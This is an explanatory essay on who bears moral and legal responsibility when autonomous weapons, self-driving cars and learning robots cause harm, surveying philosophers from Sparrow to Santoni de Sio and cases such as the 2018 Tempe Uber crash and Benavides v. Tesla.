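2. If an autonomous weapon chooses its own targets, its programmers cannot justly answer for its choices.
3. Nor can the officer who sent it into action.
4. Nor can the weapon itself.
5. There are no other candidates.
6. Therefore, it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow defends the first step as a matter of respect. He writes that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing enemy soldiers, we treat them "like vermin". He adds that their relatives are entitled to know who decided to kill them and why.

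Sparrow would blame the programmers if they had been negligent, but he thinks the attack could happen even if they weren't. They may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk by using it. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming the programmers for such choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

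Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage accepts that some shells will land off target and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning covers the weapons of 2007. He rejects it for more autonomous weapons because the officer's orders would influence the weapon's choice of target without determining it. He also finds it odd to treat a "smart" weapon, which armies buy because it can tell targets apart, as if it were an inaccurate one.

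Sparrow argues that the machine itself cannot be held responsible because nobody could punish it. An army could dock its wages, lock it up or destroy it, and this might satisfy people's wish for revenge. But he thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that others could pity. If we punished the machine and then learned that another aircraft had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had wronged the machine and owed it compensation. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this standard. If one did, it would be a person, so sending it to war in place of human soldiers would no longer spare armies the loss of soldiers.

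He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions but do not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. In his view, their commanders do not control them, so nobody is responsible for the people they kill.

The comparison also suggests a reply, since the law does punish people who put children into combat. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, of enlisting children under 15 and using them to fight. The prosecutor does not have to show that the commander chose any of the children's victims, because sending children into battle is itself the crime. A similar law could punish an officer who releases a weapon he cannot control.

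Sparrow's imagined case is also rather unusual, because the aircraft recognises a surrender and decides to ignore it. A real weapon is more likely to fail to recognise the surrender. Investigators could then ask whether anyone had tested the weapon's ability to recognise surrender, which is an ordinary question about negligence.

Sparrow has since put more weight on respect itself, and argues that autonomous weapons fail to convey respect for the enemy. The reply *Robots and Respect* (2016) contends that weapons armies already accept convey no more respect.

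### If the machine is only a tool

Modern defenders of the instrumental view, which goes back to Aristotle's discussion of shuttles and plectrums, agree with Sparrow that the machine is not responsible, but they conclude that people must be.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems cannot be moral agents because they have no intentions of their own. She does not regard them as neutral, since designers build their intentions into them and users add theirs. In a 2015 article she denied that the technology itself makes a responsibility gap inevitable, because people decide how to divide accountability while developing a machine and can refuse to accept a machine that nobody will answer for. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argued more bluntly in her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* that people own robots and decide what goals they have, so treating a robot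 as a person to blame mainly helps its owners and makers escape responsibility.

Others apply this view to current machines. A post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *The moral case for the development of autonomous weapon systems* (2022), holds that military robots get their goals from humans and cannot commit war crimes, only malfunction or make mistakes. In *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, Miller (2025) deliberately limits his claims to existing robots. He argues that they cannot recognise moral considerations, let alone act on them, and should be instruments under tight human control.

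*Artificial moral agents are infeasible with foreseeable technologies* proposes a formal test of whether a machine is a moral agent. The test traces who or what supplied the rules the machine follows. If another machine supplied them, the test traces that machine's rules in the same way. If every such chain ends with people outside the system after a finite number of steps, the machine is not a moral agent and those people are responsible for it. A mousetrap's chain ends after one step. The paper claims that machines that learn from experience are not moral agents either, because the program that modifies their behaviour is itself fixed, and a programmer wrote it.

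Matthias could object that the programmer supplied only part of the rule. Suppose a Mars rover crosses smooth grey ground safely several times, learns from this to drive over such ground, and then sinks into it. A person wrote the learning program, but the rule it learned also depended on the Martian terrain, which nobody supplied.

A bigger problem is that going from "the robot has no responsibility" to "people have all of it" assumes there is always a fixed amount to share out. In the Mars sandstorm nobody was to blame, and the technician was not guilty just because the vehicle was a mere tool. The instrumental view shows that people should look for a human culprit before they blame a robot, but there may not be one. Johnson's version avoids this difficulty because she treats accountability as something people arrange in advance. The Irish Times reports that Matthias now thinks closing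 the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

### Robots as moral agents

Some philosophers would fill the gap with the robot. Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, a paper first published in 2006, requires a yes to three questions:

- Is the robot significantly autonomous, meaning that no other agent directly controls it?
- Is its behaviour intentional, or at least so complex and apparently deliberate that we have to describe it in terms of intentions to do good or harm?
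- Is it in a position of responsibility, so that its behaviour only makes sense if it has a duty to someone?

A remotely driven robot fails on the first question because a person controls it directly. A future robot nurse could pass all three if it worked without direct control, seemed to act deliberately and behaved as if it believed it had a duty to its patients. Sullins does not require the belief to be real. He compares robots to guide dogs, which people praise along with their trainers, but accepts that no robot in the near future will have a dog's mental abilities.

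Sullins also answers the objection that robots only do what people program them to do. Selmer Bringsjord had illustrated this objection with PERI, a robot that held or dropped a globe as programmed. Adding a random element would make PERI less predictable but no freer. Sullins replies that upbringing and brain chemistry program people too, so by this standard people would not be moral agents either.

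Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), respond that it matters how an agent came by its values. They accept, for the sake of argument, that engineers could give a robot every ability a moral agent needs, including consciousness and the ability to criticise its own values. They then borrow a story from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann works twelve hours a day at philosophy because she loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and prefers a more varied one, until their dean has her brainwashed into having Ann's values. Although the two women now have the same values, only Ann's are her own.

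Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in Beth's position. Even a robot that learns has to start with an aim, such as a high score in reinforcement learning, or it would have no reason to do anything. An engineer chose that aim, and the robot cannot get rid of it.

This answers Sullins only if engineering a robot is more like brainwashing than like raising a child. Babies are also born with aims that they didn't choose and can't shed, such as avoiding pain. Hakli and Mäkelä say that the source of such a compulsion need not be an agent, which makes the comparison with human evolution harder to avoid. Their practical point about manufacturers is strong. If a company chose its robot's aims, it would be strange to excuse the company because the robot had those aims.

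Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, sets a lower standard for robot responsibility. She argues that when people praise and blame each other, they respond to behaviour rather than to the reasons behind it, which they can't observe. A robot that reliably followed moral rules would therefore count as responsible by the standards people use. But responsibility gaps concern machines that have done something terrible, and a machine's earlier good behaviour does not establish who should answer for it.

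### Collaborators and commanders

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, accepts that automated cars and military robots act, but denies that they act alone. He distinguishes several kinds of agency. The simplest agents pursue a goal in response to their surroundings. More advanced agents also follow rules while doing this, and some of them work under a supervisor who can stop them. A fully responsible agent can also understand criticism and respond by defending what it did or changing its behaviour. Nyholm attributes all but the last of these kinds of agency to current robots.

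Nyholm compares a child who plays with toys while a parent watches with one who rakes leaves because the parent said so. The first child acts on its own initiative, while the second takes part in a collaboration that the parent started and supervises, even if the child does most of the raking. Similarly, if an adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative, the adult is responsible even though the child holds the gun. Nyholm thinks a military robot is like the child raking leaves, because officers set its goals and engineers adjust it when the officers are dissatisfied.

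Nyholm and Sparrow both compare robots to children but reach opposite conclusions. Their examples differ largely in how the children are supervised. Nyholm's bank robber is in the room and would step in if necessary, whereas Sparrow's commander has sent the children out of sight. A robot on a good radio link is more like the first case, and one whose link the enemy has jammed is more like the second.

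Nyholm also counts engineers who update the software as supervisors. An update made after an accident cannot prevent it, so this kind of supervision helps more to establish who is responsible for a second accident than for the first. He accepts that there could be real gaps in responsibility if people lost all control of a robot. For other cases, he recommends asking who was supervising the machine, who could stop it, whose preferences it followed, who could best observe it and who understood roughly how it worked. The answers may point to different people, and he does not claim to know how to weigh them.

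Himmelreich (2019) argues more directly that commanders can be morally responsible for the harm autonomous weapons inflict, because they are in command. He reconstructs the argument for the responsibility gap and rejects its assumption that commanders have no control over whether such a weapon inflicts harm. He accepts that the weapon decides, but only in the thin sense in which a driverless car "decides" to stop at a red light.

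An officer can prevent every death the weapon might cause by keeping it in its hangar, so he has some control over whether it kills anyone, but he may have none over which building it hits. Sparrow could accept this and still say that the officer who sent the weapon out did not choose to bomb the surrendering soldiers.

### Foreseeing the kind of harm but not the case

Much of the disagreement is over whether a person can be to blame for a particular harm if he foresaw harms of that kind but could not have foreseen this one.

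Matthias considers the reply that the lift company knows its failure rate, for example that 97% of its lifts run within 1% of their best performance. He rejects this reply in a footnote because such a figure doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. In another footnote, he allows that the company might be responsible for selling such lifts if its manual hid the dangers. He calls this "a different point", but it may be the most important one for an investigator.

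Nyholm accepts that a person is responsible for the harm done by equipment he chooses to use if he knows that it is dangerous and runs on a randomising algorithm, because he knew it was unpredictable. Sparrow accepts this for artillery but not for a machine that makes its own choices. Both agree that unpredictability alone does not remove responsibility, but they disagree about whether an officer is still responsible for the result when the machine makes the choice.

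Everyday judgments mostly support the premise, with one condition. A drunk driver cannot know which pedestrian he will hit, but nobody thinks this excuses him. A health ministry that runs a vaccination campaign may also know that a few people will react badly, but most people would not blame it if the campaign was worth the risk. Blame therefore requires an unreasonable risk as well as foresight of the kind of harm. A risk can be unreasonable because it is too large, because the benefit is too small or because a safer method is available.

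In Matthias's example of a cancer program, the designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in exchange. Suppose it examines 1,000 biopsies, of which 900 are from healthy patients, and wrongly reports cancer in 5% of those. The designers can expect about 45 false alarms but cannot predict which patients will receive them. If the alternative was no diagnosis at all, the trade was probably reasonable and nobody is to blame for the 45. But if a second test costing a few pounds would have caught most of them, whoever left it out bears some responsibility, even without knowing who the patients would be.

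This kind of foresight is greater higher up an organisation. If a weapon attacks a wrong target with probability p on each mission, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful attack in n missions is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is one in 1,000, an officer who orders a single mission has a 0.1% chance of causing a wrongful attack and might reasonably be surprised by one. A ministry that approves 5,000 missions has a 99.3% chance of causing at least one, so it should not be surprised when that happens.

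The first of three remaining difficulties is that the calculation requires a value for p. If the machine keeps learning in the field, earlier tests may no longer describe its behavior, and the people who deploy it may not know how much risk they are taking. Deploying it without knowing the risk seems reckless if they could have frozen the learning and tested the result, but less so if nobody at the time knew how to test such a machine.

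Blame can also depend on luck. If two officers release identical weapons in identical conditions and only one weapon hits a farmhouse, both took the same risk, but only one is likely to face an inquiry. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin raised this objection about driverless cars. They proposed that all users share responsibility through a tax or compulsory insurance, rather than punishing the unlucky ones. Nyholm suspects that many people would find this unsatisfying. He cites Danaher's idea of a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

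Finally, the officer may be guilty of less than the victims' families want. Releasing an unreliable weapon near civilians may be reckless, but it is not the same as deciding to kill prisoners. In Sparrow's example, no human made the decision to kill, and evidence about risk cannot change that. In this sense the gap survives, though it is much narrower than the one Matthias described. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem, though this is easier to accept for a lift than for a bomber.

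### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define what people would need to demand of a machine to prevent such gaps. Diplomats were already calling for "meaningful human control" over weapons without agreeing on what it was. The two philosophers based their definition on John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which is also where Matthias found his notion of control. They set two conditions:

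- **Tracking:** the machine must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it must be possible to trace what the machine does back to at least one person, in its design or its use, who understands what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold him or her responsible for those effects.

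Neither condition requires a person to operate the machine directly. By this definition, people could have meaningful control over a machine that runs unattended for days, but not over one whose operator presses "approve" without knowing what he is approving.

One of Matthias's cases can serve as a test. He imagines that an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog that could learn, discovers that galloping saves its battery, gallops around a flat and injures a small child.

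The robot dog fails the tracking condition. Its owners have an obvious reason to want it to slow down near a child, but its gait depends on its battery and the carpet, not on whether a child is in its path. An off switch would not help much, since the dog would probably reach the child before a parent could switch it off. The engineers could fix this by adding a sensor that detects people and a speed limit near them that the learning program cannot change.

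Whether the dog passes the tracing condition depends on what the people involved knew. The parents may have read that it could learn new words, but not that it could change the way it ran. An engineer understood the machine well enough if he told it to save energy, knew that this could change its gait and knew that it would live among children. If he also understood that he would have to answer for it, the collision can be traced back to him. But if one team wrote the learning program for a laboratory robot and another put it in a toy, perhaps nobody knew both that the gait could change and that the dog would live among children. In that case the dog fails the tracing condition.

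The dog can meet one condition without the other. If it fails only on tracking, it is badly controlled, but somebody is answerable for it. If it fails only on tracing, it may behave well for years, but nobody will be answerable when it does something wrong.

The definition does not settle whose reasons are relevant when, for example, a manufacturer wants a long battery life and the parents want a slow dog. Tracing also encourages companies to nominate a responsible person who has taken a training course but has no real influence. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because he absorbs the blame in a crash much as the front of a car absorbs the impact. Still, someone can check the conditions before anyone is hurt. Sparrow's argument would not apply to a weapon that clearly met both.

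### Whom people blame

Hellström (2012), in *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, predicts that people will blame robots more as the robots' "autonomous power" grows. He defines this as the amount and level of actions, interactions and decisions that an agent can perform on its own. A landmine is fully autonomous, since nobody tells it when to explode, but it has very little autonomous power because it can do only one thing in response to one signal. A robot that could act on the order "secure that hill" would have much more. Hellström points out that people already judge each other this way, expecting a general to answer for more than a private does.

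This is a claim about what people tend to do, and he says the tendency may not be justified. He also suggests that punishing a robot might make sense if it learned from praise and blame. That would answer Sparrow's objection only if punishment were meant to change behaviour. Sparrow thinks punishment has to make the offender suffer, and a robot that adjusts its weights after a bad score may not suffer.

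Experiments mostly support Hellström's prediction. In 1995 Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett asked 29 computer science students about two computer errors, one that gave patients too much radiation and another that rejected qualified job applicants. Only 21% held the computer morally responsible. In 2006 Taemie Kim and Pamela Hinds compared two versions of a delivery robot. One asked a person for confirmation at one point in the task, and the other decided for itself whether to continue. People blamed the more autonomous version more.

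Caleb Furlough, Thomas Stokes and Douglas Gillan (2021) had people read about human–robot teams that failed at a task and divide the blame between the human, the robot and the circumstances. The robot received almost as little blame as the circumstances when it was not autonomous, and almost as much as the human when it was.

Markus Kneer and Markus Christen (2024) tested Sparrow's example on people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the autonomous weapon morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who worked with it. Many of them evidently disagree with Sparrow's premise that it makes no sense to blame the machine.

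How a survey asks about blame affects its results. In scenarios from studies by Bertram Malle and two colleagues (2019), an artificial intelligence, an autonomous drone or a human pilot had to decide whether to launch a missile at terrorists when a child might die. Only 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgments about the artificial intelligence, and 51% about the drone. A survey that required everyone to divide 100 points of blame would not record those doubts.

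People may also assign responsibility to something they regard as a tool. In a study by Louis Longin, Bahador Bahrami and Ophelia Deroy (2023), participants divided responsibility between a driver and the car's warning system if the system used artificial intelligence, but not if it was purely mechanical, although they considered both kinds of system mere tools. This suggests that calling robots tools may not keep the blame on people.

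These results don't show who deserves blame. Participants read a short story in which the experimenter has settled the facts, and some of them may use "blame" to mean only that the robot caused the accident. Even if they all meant moral blame, they could be wrong. The results matter more to philosophers like Gogoshin, who start from how people actually hold each other responsible, but answering a question about an imaginary robot is very different from resenting a real one that has killed a friend.

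Such experiments are more useful for predicting which excuses the public will accept. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) worries less about robots becoming moral agents than about commanders using them as a pretext for giving up their own judgment. That pretext may well work if the public partly excuses an officer because his weapon was autonomous, as Kneer and Christen's participants did.

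## Cars, robotaxis and general-purpose robots, 2012 to 2026

Judges, unlike philosophers, have to decide who is responsible, and since 2012 they have faced this question mostly in cases about cars. In May 2012, Nevada issued Google the first American licence to test a self-driving car on public roads.

Google and Tesla responded differently to the question of responsibility after crashes in 2016. In February, one of Google's test cars collided with a bus in California. In its accident report, quoted by Nyholm, Google admitted that "we clearly bear some responsibility". In May, a Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, hit a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla replied that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Both companies promised to improve their software, so neither denied that it had played a causal part.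 But Google was testing a car meant to drive itself, while Tesla had sold a system that needed a driver to supervise it.

### Who watches the road

SAE International, an engineers' association that writes standards for the car industry, published a scale of driving automation in 2014. In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) describe the person's role on this scale as ranging from "hands-on to mind-off".

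| Level | What the system does | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system cannot cope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns the driver or brakes briefly in an emergency | The driver | The driver is already driving |
| 1 | Steers or controls the speed | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 2 | Steers and controls the speed | The driver | The driver, at any moment |
| 3 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | **The system** | The driver, when the system asks |
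| 4 | Does all the driving in certain conditions | The system | The system, which brings the car to a safe stop |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | The system | The system |

Levels 2 and 3 look much the same from outside, since the car steers and brakes by itself while someone sits behind the wheel. A level 2 driver must watch the road constantly and correct the car without being prompted, while a level 3 driver may look away until the system alerts them to take over. If the car hits someone while the driver is reading, a level 2 driver has failed in their duty, but a level 3 driver has done nothing wrong unless the system had already alerted them. Because a machine cannot owe anyone a duty, the law must make another person or company responsible for the system's monitoring of the road once the driver may look away, and the SAE scale does not specify who that is.

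Level 2 automation requires drivers to monitor the system, a job Bainbridge thought people did badly. In 2013 Google filmed employees trying a motorway driving system that needed supervision. John Krafcik, who later ran Google's self-driving business, said in 2017 that some had put on make-up and one had fallen asleep. The company gave up on cars that relied on a person to take over.

Level 3 automation allows the driver to be inattentive but requires them to take over when the system requests it. United Nations rules for such systems on motorways give the driver at least ten seconds after the request before the car starts bringing itself to a stop. In ten seconds, a car travels about 170 metres at 60 km/h and 360 metres at 130 km/h. If a pedestrian steps out 40 metres ahead, the driver has no time to take over, so the system has to react by itself.

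### What happened in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted for self-driving tests killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph under the software's control, with Uber's test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel.

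The software predicted an object's path from its type and recent positions, but it discarded the earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Where it expected her to go |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Nowhere |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Nowhere |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Nowhere, or along the next lane |
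| 2.6 | Bicycle | Nowhere |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Nowhere, but partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path; emergency |

Anyone who plotted those positions together would have seen something moving steadily across the road. Uber's designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

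Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so in an emergency the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. If braking within the limits could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the car would sound an alert and slow down gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

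Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the one-second wait began. Tempe police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. Full braking might just have saved her if the brakes had responded instantly. With a lag of 0.2 seconds, the car would have hit her at roughly 14 mph instead of 39. These rough figures suggest that the limits the engineers had chosen made a large difference.

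Uber's procedures required Vasquez to watch the road, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and report unusual events on a tablet. Video from inside the car showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. The last time, she looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

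Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. But her lawyers said that it was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at Uber's messaging program for staff on a work phone, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact, and named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It said contributing causes included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. Uber had recordings of its operators but rarely checked them. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the operators in each car from two to one, Fortune (2019) reported, and the unit running the tests had no formal safety plan. Uber told investigators that its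 revised software would have begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with Herzberg's death. Elish uses the term for cases in which a person takes the blame for the failure of a system over which they had only limited control. Whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish stresses that this can happen without anyone intending it.

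One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought the reactor had too much water, but it was losing water through a jammed valve. They could not directly read the level of cooling water in the steam generator and had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored a filter that kept clogging. The presidential commission recognised these wider problems but wrote that "except for human failures" the accident would have been minor, and newspapers mostly blamed the operators.

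Tempe fits the concept because Vasquez was the only person prosecuted. Other people had written the one-second wait into the software, switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and removed the second operator. Each of those choices made a lapse of attention more likely to kill someone, and experiments on monitoring had given Uber plenty of reason to expect lapses.

It fits less well on control. The operators at Three Mile Island had misleading instruments, whereas Vasquez could see the road through the windscreen and had a working brake pedal. She also had both knowledge and control earlier in the trip, when she chose to look at a phone. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only", which was true, although Uber had designed that job badly. Blaming her seems mostly fair but incomplete. The accident investigators did not conceal Uber's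 part, and Vasquez became the only defendant because of the prosecutors' later decisions.

Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* classes Uber's car as level 3 and questions whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly. Others would call it level 4, because SAE's rules classify a prototype by the level its designers are aiming for. But Uber told Vasquez to watch the road throughout, which a driver must do at level 2 but not at level 3 or 4.

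### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died and he was severely injured. A Florida jury later had to assign McGee and Tesla each a percentage of the responsibility.

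In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It valued the losses at $129 million, and Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which do not depend on its share of responsibility. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs.

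Autopilot is a level 2 system, so McGee should have been watching the road, and the jury put most of the fault on him. The case against Tesla was that it had misled drivers about what Autopilot could do and let them use it on roads it was not designed for. A company that tells drivers to supervise a system while encouraging them to think they needn't is interfering with their knowledge, which is one of the two conditions for blame. Tesla's strongest reply was that McGee alone caused the crash, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control.

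The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supported" it, and Tesla appealed to the federal Eleventh Circuit. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026), which relayed a report by the website Electrek. That limit would cut the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million. A manufacturers' association also urged the court to throw out the verdict, complaining that it punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026).

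The plaintiffs answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence both that McGee was misled and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). Tesla was still asking the court to vacate the verdict on 9 November (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). Until the court rules, the 33% is a jury's finding about one crash, not a settled rule for level 2 cars.

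The Florida jury was deciding on compensation and punitive damages, while the Arizona prosecutors in the Tempe case were deciding on criminal charges, so the two outcomes are not direct opposites. Uber also paid Herzberg's family, but it did so in a settlement, so no jury determined its percentage of responsibility.

### Britain's authorised companies

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides who will answer for a self-driving car before it goes on the road. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally without anyone monitoring it "with a view to immediate intervention". Each approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", probably its manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. This company must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. If the car drives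 dangerously or breaks traffic law, regulators can fine the company, order it to fix the problem, or withdraw the authorisation.

The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person cannot be convicted of offences that arise from the driving, such as speeding or running a red light. They must still insure the car, keep it roadworthy, stay fit to drive, and take over within a set time when the car asks. If they ignore the request, they lose this protection when the time runs out. Cars without a user-in-charge, such as robotaxis, need a licensed operator.

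Under the Act, a company can be prosecuted for withholding safety information from regulators or giving them false information, but not for careless driving in the driver's place. The penalties are heavier if the false or missing information leads to someone being killed or seriously injured. American prosecutors have already punished a company in a similar way. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a woman in San Francisco whom another car had knocked into its path. It stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Cruise later admitted filing a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for misleading investigators, not for the way the car drove.

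A separate British law from 2018 covers compensation. When a self-driving car causes a crash, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim doesn't have to work out whether the software or a sensor failed.

Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had immunity under the 2024 Act, because both were supposed to be ready to intervene immediately. The Act does make it an offence to market a car in a way that could mislead people into thinking it drives itself, which is close to what the Florida plaintiffs accused Tesla of. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

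### Software as a product

Since 1985 people in what is now the European Union have been able to claim compensation for injuries from defective products without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether standalone software counted as a product. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product whether it runs in a car, on a phone or on a remote server. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially.

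Under the old rules, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect arose after it released the product. The new rules keep it liable for what it still controls, including updates and any failure to supply an update needed for safety. A court judging whether a product was defective must also consider the product's ability to keep learning. If Matthias's robot dog learned to gallop after it was sold and injured a child, the manufacturer could not escape liability simply by showing that the dog did not gallop when it left the factory.

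The directive also makes some claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and may presume a defect if the company refuses. It may also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The company can rebut the presumption in either case. These rules should help someone injured by a car because of a fault in software that only the manufacturer can examine.

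Under the directive, claimants can recover money for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but they don't get a finding that anyone behaved badly. The directive can therefore close a gap in compensation without closing the gap in moral responsibility that Matthias and Sparrow described. In many countries, the manufacturer may still argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time.

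### Remote driving and remote assistance

Robotaxis have nobody in the driver's seat, but their operators employ people who can see through the cars' cameras. In remote driving, which is teleoperation, a person steers and brakes over a data link. In remote assistance, the person answers a question or proposes a route, while the car's software still steers and brakes.

Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025 and treats the remote operator as the car's driver. The German company Vay uses remote drivers to deliver hire cars to customers, who then drive the cars themselves. The connection has to stay fast throughout the remote drive because the operator controls the car continuously, and signal delay made that kind of control impossible for a lunar arm.

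At a Senate hearing in February 2026, Mauricio Peña, chief safety officer of Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, testified that its remote staff guide the cars but do not drive them. Senator Ed Markey objected when Peña said that some of them work in the Philippines. Waymo later told Markey that it had about 70 of these staff on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or more than 40 cars each, which is too few staff to drive the whole fleet. Tesla told him that its remote staff could take direct control of a robotaxi at low speed as a last resort, so one company may use both remote guidance and remote driving on the same car.

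Remote assistance tolerates delay much better than remote driving does, because a car can often stand still while it waits for advice. But when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's cars requested confirmation from staff before treating the lights as four-way stops, as they were supposed to do. Waymo said the surge of requests created a backlog and the delays contributed to congestion.

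Assistants can also give wrong answers. The NTSB described a case in Austin in January 2026 in which a Waymo car sent an assistant a query about whether a school bus ahead had its signals on. The assistant answered no, although they were flashing, and the car drove past the bus. The software was steering, but the assistant had given it wrong information, and engineers had decided how far the car should rely on a person viewing video. An investigator would need the question, the answer and the video the assistant saw.

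### Learning from an operator's movements

In 1961, a technician taught a Unimate by moving its arm to each position, and the robot replayed those positions. In imitation learning, an operator also performs the task through the robot, but engineers use many of these demonstrations to train a model that produces new movements based on what the cameras show.

Typically an operator wears a virtual-reality headset or moves a pair of "leader" arms, much like Goertz's master arm, and repeats a task such as folding a shirt. At each moment t the computer records the camera images and joint positions, o_t, and the operator's command, a_t. Training then adjusts the model's weights, θ, to minimise

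Σ ‖a_t − π_θ(o_t)‖²,

where π_θ(o_t) is the movement the model proposes for the same images and positions. Newer models use more elaborate versions, but the aim is still to reproduce what the operator did.

If the robot holds cups below the rim, it is because the operators mostly did, not because anyone wrote a rule. The programmer chose the form of the model, how to train it, and perhaps which recordings to discard.

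Small mistakes can build up. Suppose the robot makes 500 decisions during a task and has a 0.1% chance of getting each one wrong. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. After a mistake, the robot may face a situation that isn't in the recordings, because a skilled operator would not have got into it, so its next decision is more likely to be wrong too. A common remedy is for an operator to take over when the robot makes a mistake and add the correction to the training data.

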